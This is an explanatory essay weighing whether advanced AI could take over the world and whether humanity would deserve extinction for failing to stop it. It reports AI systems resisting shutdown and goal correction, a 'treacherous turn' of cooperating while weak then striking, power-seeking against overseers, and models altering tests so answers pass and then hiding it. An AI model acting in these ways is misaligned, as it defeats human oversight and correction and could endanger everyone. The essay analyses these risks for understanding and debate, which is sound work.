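# Will advanced AI take over the world, and would humanity deserve its fate if it failed to prevent it?

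## The two questions and the terms they use

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems would gain lasting control over the world's future against the will of humans. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the mid-twentieth century and still disagree widely about how likely it is. Some people also make the moral claim that humanity would deserve to die out if it let a takeover happen.

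The forecast depends on what AI systems engineers can build, how those systems behave and how well people can contain them. The moral claim is conditional, so it could be true even if no takeover ever happened, just as a driver who runs a red light would deserve a fine even if every driver stopped.

Neither claim implies the other. Imagine a town below a dam. If the concrete is crumbling and nobody has told the townspeople, a flood is likely and they do not deserve it. Now suppose that the dam has one chance in a thousand of failing, and that the townspeople, who know this, have sold the emergency sluice gear and spent the money. A flood is unlikely, but if it came, a harsh judge might hold that they had earned it. (Whether they had earned drowning, as opposed to wet cellars, is a further matter.)

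The two claims are connected in one way. If a takeover were certain whatever anyone did, not preventing it wouldn't count as a failure, and nobody could be blamed for it. A takeover can be very likely without being unavoidable.

### Five terms

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The program AlphaGo Zero went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player, according to *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But it was not a superintelligence, because it could only play Go. The stage before superintelligence is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least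 as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

Writers define the highest level of AI capability differently. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026), a survey of expert positions, records both a weaker definition (smarter than the brightest human minds) and a stronger one (smarter than all of humanity combined). A system that meets only the weaker definition might still lose a contest with several billion people who have laboratories and armies.

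An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its makers did not intend. "Pursues" here means that the system's actions steer towards some result, whether or not it has any feelings about it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives an example. Programmers give an AI the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Once it is capable enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain achieves the goal more fully and reliably. This satisfies the goal as written, but it isn't what the programmers meant. A misaligned system need not be dangerous, though, since most are too weak to do much in pursuit of their aims.

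In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over people. For example, AI systems might run the power grids, factories and weapons of most countries and keep running after governments order a shutdown, with nobody ever regaining control. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of such systems, acknowledges in *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* that a takeover does not necessarily mean that everyone dies. If an AI seized a data centre for a week and then lost it, that would be an incident rather than a takeover.

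Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to shape their future, whether or not they survive. For example, machines could keep people comfortable, fed and healthy while making every important decision, so that no vote, strike or revolt would change anything. A takeover would disempower humans by definition, but people could also consent to disempowerment. Amadori and colleagues describe how humans could cede control gradually as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. If people agreed to every step, no AI would have overridden their will, unless they later asked for control back and could not get it.

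Human extinction means that no humans remain alive. It could be a side effect of a takeover, as in Amadori and colleagues' example of an AI that covers the planet with data centres and power plants, leaving no room for anything else. It could also happen without a takeover if a terrorist group used an obedient AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, makes the same distinction between people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. He also notes that insiders use "p(doom)" loosely for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

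### How the idea developed

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand (1863), was the first well-known version. Writing four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Butler argued that people were breeding their own successors by improving machines a little every day. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The machines would treat them kindly, because they would need human hands for repair and reproduction, so humans would be disempowered but not extinct. In a tone between joke and alarm, Butler then called for the destruction of every machine. He wrote that if people said this was impossible, it would prove that we were already "acquiescent in our bondage".

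In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen each other's thinking, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, much as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He welcomed it and thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

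Later writers questioned that proviso. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, replied that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Bostrom added in 2014 that good behaviour in tests might prove little, because an AI could cooperate while it was weak and strike once it was strong. He named this pattern the treacherous turn. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI gave their own forecast in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

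The meaning of "singularity" has changed. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, traced the word to a conversation recalled by the mathematician Stan Ulam, in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress so fast that human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. For Vinge, the cause had to be the creation of minds greater than human ones. He used "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future stop working because such minds are driving events. He thought they could come from AI projects, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-level mind that runs faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which differs in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might still produce no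 human insight after a thousand years.

Nineteen years later, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used "technological singularity" as another name for Good's intelligence explosion, the chain of events that leads fairly quickly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity. This narrower sense is the common one in writing on AI risk today. It leaves out the other three routes and emphasizes a process in which AI improves AI in a self-accelerating loop, whereas Vinge emphasized a horizon that nobody can see past. Many authors now avoid "singularity" and write "intelligence explosion", including Rendall and colleagues, who extend the loop from software to the quality of AI chips and the capacity to manufacture them. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which has not yet passed.

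The question reached a much wider public in the second week of September 2026, when people who build these systems gave odds on human extinction under their own names. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that current models pose a low risk and that his worry was a future superintelligence. The next day VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported the posts alongside warnings that OpenAI's leaders had issued days before. The New Republic, in *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*, also reported a letter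 in which more than 1,000 research staff at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, whom International Business Times quoted in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, said she was shocked but suspected that some of the messaging could be marketing ahead of the two companies' expected stock-market listings. Coxon also raised the question of blame when he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", though he was blaming two companies, while the claim that humanity would deserve extinction blames everyone.

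### The two arguments

The case for expecting a takeover comes down to three premises.

1. **Capability premise.** People will build superintelligence.
2. **Motive premise.** Some superintelligent system will seek to take power.
3. **Success premise.** That system will succeed, and its control will last.

If all three are true, an AI takeover will happen. PauseAI argues in nearly the same steps but makes permanence a separate step. Because the motive premise is only about "some" systems, a thousand well-behaved ones do not make it false if the next one makes an attempt. PauseAI stresses that it only has to happen once.

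Few people who take the argument seriously are certain of every premise, so they use it to estimate a probability. They have to judge each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If C, M and S stand for capability, motive and success, the probability of a takeover by this route is P(C) × P(M given C) × P(S given C and M). As an illustration, if each step had a probability of 80 per cent, the result would be about 51 per cent.

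Bostrom's reasoning also fits this frame. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of his book, includes as part of the success premise that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. Two other theses in the map support the motive premise. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same means, including survival, resources and power, are useful for very different final goals.

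The survey by Amadori and colleagues helps to show which premises people dispute. One camp expects AI to replace much human labour without overturning the basic order of economies and states, so its members mostly doubt that AI will be as powerful as the capability premise implies. Another camp expects superintelligence within years and thinks that whichever country or company gets it first will dominate the rest. Its members accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence could outmanoeuvre everyone, but they expect its builders to find a way to control it in time, so they disagree with the motive premise. Those who foresee extinction or permanent disempowerment accept all three premises.

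The moral claim has no standard text comparable to Bostrom's book. It tends to come as a remark, and a remark leaves its assumptions unstated. Spelled out, it needs these:

1. **Subject premise.** Humanity can be at fault as a whole.
2. **Fault premise.** Failing to prevent a takeover is blameworthy.
3. **Penalty premise.** Extinction is what that fault deserves.

It follows from these that humanity would deserve extinction if it failed to prevent a takeover. The argument depends on the idea of desert, the philosophical term for the good or bad that someone deserves because of what they are or have done. The best-known theory of deserved punishment is retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrong, whether or not the suffering does any good.

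Desert differs from other reasons for accepting the end of humanity. A successionist, who thinks it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity, may believe that humans have done nothing wrong. The fault premise concerns only the failure to prevent a takeover. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A reader might conclude from this rule that a species which treats animals badly has lost its claim to kindness from machines, but mistreating animals is a different fault from failing to prevent a takeover.

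Joining the two arguments also requires another premise, because the takeover argument concludes that humans lose control of their future, while the penalty premise is about humans being dead. PauseAI adds the premise that a takeover would probably be bad for most humans, and counts the death of everyone among the most likely outcomes. Someone who rejected that premise could still accept the whole takeover argument, but would then have to ask whether humanity deserved to live like Butler's horses and dogs.

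## Whether AI could quickly become far more capable than people

The capability premise is that people will build superintelligence, whenever and however quickly that happens. Most of the dispute about it concerns speed, because the best-known reason for expecting superintelligence is Good's intelligence explosion. If Good was right, superintelligence could follow soon after the first AI that does AI research as well as people do. Even if not, it might still arrive, but more slowly and for other reasons.

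### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine, one better than people at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this works only if each new machine designs a better one in turn, a step that Good left unstated. The argument also gives no reason to think that anyone will build the first ultraintelligent machine. Even if each machine does design a better one, an explosion may not follow, because the gains could shrink. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total never reaches 20 points.

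The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill these gaps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a system at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises were:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
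3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

Chalmers's premises imply that there will be AI++, meaning AI far more capable than people. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create better ones, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He took "before long" to mean within centuries.

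The third premise holds only if the gains do not shrink. Chalmers supported it with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the gains compound. He recognised that an opponent could deny the thesis, and much of the later debate is about whether it is true.

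### The mathematics of the loop

Let A be the level of AI software, for example the amount of useful work that an AI can do with a given quantity of computing power. Suppose that AI does all the research that improves A. The speed of improvement then depends on A itself, and a common way to write this is

dA/dt = k·A^r

dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves, the constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly better software speeds up further improvement. When A doubles, the speed doubles if r is 1, quadruples if r is 2, and rises by about 40 per cent if r is 0.5.

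After each doubling, A has twice as far to go to the next one. The next doubling therefore takes 2 divided by 2^r times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of 12 months, the results are:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | just under 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
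| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | about 75 years |

At r = 2 the infinite series 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on adds up to 24, so the equation makes A infinite after 24 months. This mathematical singularity occurs for any r above 1. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the same pattern in 1985 for AI researchers who run on ever faster computers. In his example, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the whole series ends after four. At r = 1 growth is exponential, like compound interest. At r = 0.5 the software never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer.

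Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The claim is that the equation could fit well for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability, before something stops the growth.

He also argues that the equation makes a singularity look too easy because it treats improvement as continuous, whereas developers must design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below a month, at most 24 cycles fit into 24 months. Each adds a finite gain, so A stays finite however large the gains are. A true singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period, which Ord thinks highly unlikely.

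Growth could still be faster than exponential for some time. Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would start at the pace of human researchers and accelerate as AI shortens the loop. Growth would then settle into a much faster exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. Even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring a decade of progress every year.

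There is also no agreed way to put a number on intelligence. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which is a logarithm of playing strength, but exponentially on a scale of playing strength itself. A value of r may therefore depend as much on the choice of scale as on the machine.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he rejects the claim that self-improving AI will then grow orders of magnitude more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until it controls humanity's fate. He considers this claim extraordinary, so he thinks it needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds too little of it in Chalmers and Bostrom.

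Rapid growth often slows. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating trend to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at about 11 billion around 2100. The example still applies to Good's argument, even though Good described a mechanism and the population forecasters only extended a curve. The economist Michael Kremer later modelled a feedback loop between population and technology that also produces this kind of growth, and population growth slowed anyway.

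Thorstad's best-documented objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Hardware capacity kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, only because companies devoted far more labour and money to improving computer chips. The productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

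The main reply is that an AI research loop would supply its own extra researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one such company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

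To see whether such a workforce could outrun the shortage of ideas, they use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which corresponds to r in the earlier equation. It is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Thorstad's fishing pond is a good reason to think that β is positive, but the loop still accelerates if λ is larger. (Chan and colleagues use the letter r for the ratio λ/β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

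They take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 study of three subfields of AI research. λ averaged 1.40 and β averaged 1.01, so the exponent is 1.39 and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long training efficiency has recently taken to double, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half.

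The data behind this calculation are weak. For two of the three subfields, the range of plausible ratios extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published authors as a stand-in for research labour. They also studied a period in which computing power grew very fast, so some of the apparent return to research may have come from more chips. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, but the standard model caps λ at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The calculation could also err in the other direction, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

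Thorstad also objects that a process with bottlenecks can go no faster than its slowest necessary part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose that training a model has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI reduces the computing power needed for one stage to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and progress stalls after that initial gain.

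Experiments could slow AI progress because they require computing power. If they must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Developers can already extrapolate from very small ones, but some ideas may only prove useful at full scale.

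Training time is another possible bottleneck. A major training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues calculate that the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so a three-month run would have to produce about six doublings at once. AI could avoid this by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far either approach can go.

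Hardware also has physical limits. Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others think it already has. But better algorithms let people do more with the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such improvements cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

However, software progress may depend on hardware. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved much faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues construct an extreme case in which better software helps only while there is enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, if the stock of chips stopped growing, AI would eventually stop improving too. This version of the hardware objection is harder to answer because it applies even to an intelligence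 explosion that runs on existing chips.

### Measurements of AI doing AI research

AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also compared its Claude models with human researchers at making research decisions. Models from 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. In September Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

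These are a company's figures about itself, and they mostly measure how much work AI does rather than how much faster AI improves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI that helps with research from a sustained process in which each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. People, AI systems and automated tests could carry out that process together, without a single program rewriting itself. But AI doing a growing share of the work does not prove that the process has started. Current systems also have obvious gaps in ability. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

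The most widely used measure of general progress is the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI completes successfully in half of its attempts. The horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do tasks that take an expert several months.

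That extrapolation goes far beyond what METR can measure. Ord notes that its tasks take people 16 hours at most, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons. Ord's more basic objection is that an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test. It could still be poor at learning from few examples, continuing to learn on the job, or doing original work. A short doubling time is good evidence of rapid progress on such tasks, but we can't tell from it whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

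Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less.) Their yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and their loop has three links:

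- One more point on the index raises research productivity by some fraction x.
- More research effort raises software efficiency in the same proportion. They assume this because both have roughly tripled each year.
- Each 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the three links multiply to more than 1. This means x × 1 × 6.5 > 1, so x must be at least about 15 per cent.

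To estimate x, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, estimates of how much AI sped up engineering work varied and showed no clear gain. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that compounds at about 9 per cent per point, which is their value for x. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

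The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is too uncertain to put much weight on. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has software efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent is already above it. On the other hand, they think the engineers' fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a twofold gain would make x only about 4 per cent. It is still reasonable to conclude that the threshold lies ahead. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the strength of the feedback can change later.

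Acceleration might also be narrow. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so it might become superb at optimising algorithms but stay mediocre at much else. Such a system would be far more useful than AlphaGo Zero, which only played Go, but it would not be a superintelligence unless its discoveries also improved its other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term.

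Forecasters disagree. In August 2025 METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, whether the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That would not require an intelligence explosion, since an AI could build its successor without progress speeding up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

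### If the rise is slow

Someone could accept all of Thorstad's objections and still accept the capability premise. He disputes the claim that AI will quickly become far more capable than people through accelerating self-improvement, but superintelligence might also come from decades of ordinary research. Even at r = 0.5, the software in the table becomes a thousand times better in about 75 years, well within Chalmers's "before long". That calculation leaves out new chips and growing investment. Better AI also earns its makers more money, which they spend on more chips and data, so a slower economic loop can work alongside the software loop.

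Gradual progress leads to superintelligence only if no barrier stops it. MIRI argues that human ability is not a natural ceiling, since accidents of biology limit it. For example, the human birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking, and this limited the size of the brain. Engineers can add computing power by connecting more processors, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Within a year, Go-playing AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

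These points make it unlikely that progress would stop exactly at human level, but they give weaker support to the claim that AI would become much more capable than people at nearly everything. A program can practise Go against itself without limit because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most human work lacks these features. Ord lists several limits that AI might reach before that, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Any of these could leave AI above human level in many fields and below it in others for a long time.

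Expert opinion favours the idea that AI could quickly become far more capable than people, but doesn't settle the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the participants also thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Outperforming humans at nearly all tasks is, however, a lower threshold than superintelligence.

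The speed of AI progress affects what people could do about superintelligence more than whether it arrives. If progress were fast, a laboratory might build several generations of AI before a legislature finished debating the first. If it were slow, people would have time to test systems, learn from accidents and decide not to continue. People have already stopped some of the necessary construction, though for other reasons. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. A decision to stop AI development would be one of Chalmers's defeaters. With more time to make that decision, people would find it harder to excuse a failure by saying that events moved too fast.

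## Why a superintelligent AI might try to take power

The motive premise is that at least one superintelligent AI will try to take power. Superintelligence alone doesn't guarantee this, because an AI could be far more capable than people and still do only what they asked. Defenders of the premise argue that power helps with almost any aim, so an AI with the wrong aim would have a reason to take power from the people who might stop it, even if it didn't hate humans or enjoy ruling them.

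### Final goals and useful means

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal, as most people want money for what it buys. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence does not determine final goals. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human morality better than any philosopher and use that knowledge only to predict who might interfere with making paperclips.

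Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and then do it. This assumes that reasoning can discover moral truths and that whoever discovers them will act on them, yet many intelligent people knowingly do wrong. But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. A paperclip maximiser could exist in principle, but engineers might never build anything like one.

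The instrumental convergence thesis explains why many different goals could be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took care to prevent it, the robot would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off. It would also try to get more computing power to improve its play. Bostrom's 2014 list of means useful for many different goals also included greater intelligence and better technology.

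Both authors also listed keeping one's goals unchanged. If programmers changed the paperclip maximiser's goal to making staples, it would make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them. A mistake in an AI's goals is therefore unlike an ordinary software bug, because a capable enough system would try to stop people from correcting it. Since people control the off switches, the data centres and most of the world's resources, an AI trying to protect its goals might also seek control over people.

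### Whether an AI can want anything

All this assumes that an AI can have goals. The mathematician Timothy Gowers questioned this assumption in an unpublished conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025. His main argument was that an AI could want to kill everyone only if it had wants, which he thought was far from clear. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he describes how he came to doubt this objection.

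In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had given up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, asked Gowers to advise his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed and decided to think harder about the risk. He had avoided doing so partly because he feared it would leave him with moral responsibilities he did not want. He now counts his old arguments as "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known rejoinders. He has not adopted Yudkowsky's position, and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view.

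One such rejoinder appears in UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025), an article about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A chess program protects its king and attacks yours as though it wants to win, and whether it "really" wants to makes no difference to the player who loses. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that whether Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, really wants to win is "between you and your dictionary", a phrase quoted in The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*.

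The Hinternet essay objects to this answer. It argues that what we should predict an AI will do depends on whether it has wants, and that much of the book's argument makes sense only if machines acquire real intentions. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that knowing how to build neural networks does not tell anyone what it takes for a system to have goals or interests, which is a subject for biologists and psychologists. Without their help, he thinks, we risk projecting the outlook of evolved creatures onto digital systems.

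The critics are right that "acts as though it wants to win" predicts less than it seems to. Stockfish defends its king but does nothing when the user closes the program, whereas Omohundro's robot would resist. This difference can be explained by what each system plans about. Stockfish represents a board and some pieces, while the robot is supposed to represent the room, the people in it and its own off switch, and to plan about all of them. So an AI might seek power once its planning covers the wider world, whether or not it is conscious. AI agents that write code, use tools and work on other computers are already much closer to this than Stockfish is.

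### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The forecast in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies to AI built with anything remotely like current techniques, as Soares explains in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. Their argument begins with how companies build AI. In traditional software, a programmer writes the instructions and can look for the line that caused an error. A modern AI consists of billions of numbers. During training, an automatic process runs the system on a huge set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly in whatever direction improves the results. Engineers understand this process, but they can't tell from the finished numbers what the system is aiming at. This is why Soares describes AI as "grown" rather than "crafted" in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

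Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave people a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex rather than a desire to have as many descendants as possible. These desires helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but once people had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire drives that lead it to be helpful during training but not necessarily once it has new options.

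Soares sees early signs of this. In an interview with Persuasion, he described AI systems that, when given a problem to solve, change the test so that an easier answer passes. Users have reported that when they told such a system to stop, it admitted the mistake, then did it again and hid it. Soares concludes that the system in some sense knows what its users want and does something else anyway.

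Instrumental convergence then gives the AI a motive for taking power. However strange its aims, more matter and energy would help it achieve them, and people might switch it off or build a rival. It would therefore have reasons not to leave humans in charge even if it were indifferent to them.

Testing may not allow developers to find and remove an AI's bad aims. According to UnHerd, the authors argue that nobody can safely test a system that could kill everyone if it tried. Developers have to test weaker systems and hope that the results carry over. Similarly, engineers test space rockets thoroughly on the ground, but about 30 per cent of new types still explode on their first flight.

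The evolution comparison is good evidence that a training process can produce aims that differ from its target, but weaker evidence of how large the difference will be. Developers can examine a model and retrain or discard it, whereas natural selection had no way to detect and correct early humans' liking for sugar for its own sake. Soares's example of the altered test is also weak evidence of a large difference. The behaviour is certainly unwanted, but passing tests is very close to what training rewards, so this is a familiar kind of cheating rather than an alien drive. MIRI holds that a superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. The examples make both claims more plausible, but getting from slightly wrong goals to deadly ones requires a separate argument.

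### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize part of that argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified example, an AI can either shut down, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and choose among three outcomes, A, B and C. Nobody knows how much the AI values each outcome, so suppose that the four values are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best one, so the AI does better by staying on in three cases out of four, even if it doesn't value survival itself. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would do better 99 times in 100.

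Counting gives the same result. The values 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value goes to A, B or C in 18 of them and to S in six.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for a standard model of decision-making, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each one. Suppose the futures open after one action include a copy of all the futures open after another, with only the labels of the states changed. Then, however the rewards are initially distributed, at least as many ways of swapping them between states favour the action with more futures as favour the other. Being shut down leaves only one future, so the agent tends to avoid it.

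They define the power of a state s as the average reward that an agent could obtain from there if it acted as well as possible:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward available from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s itself, because power concerns the future. γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E means the average over all the reward functions the agent might have.

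In the toy choice, suppose that each outcome's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the agent stays forever in the outcome it reaches. Staying on then has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three random values, while shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single random value.

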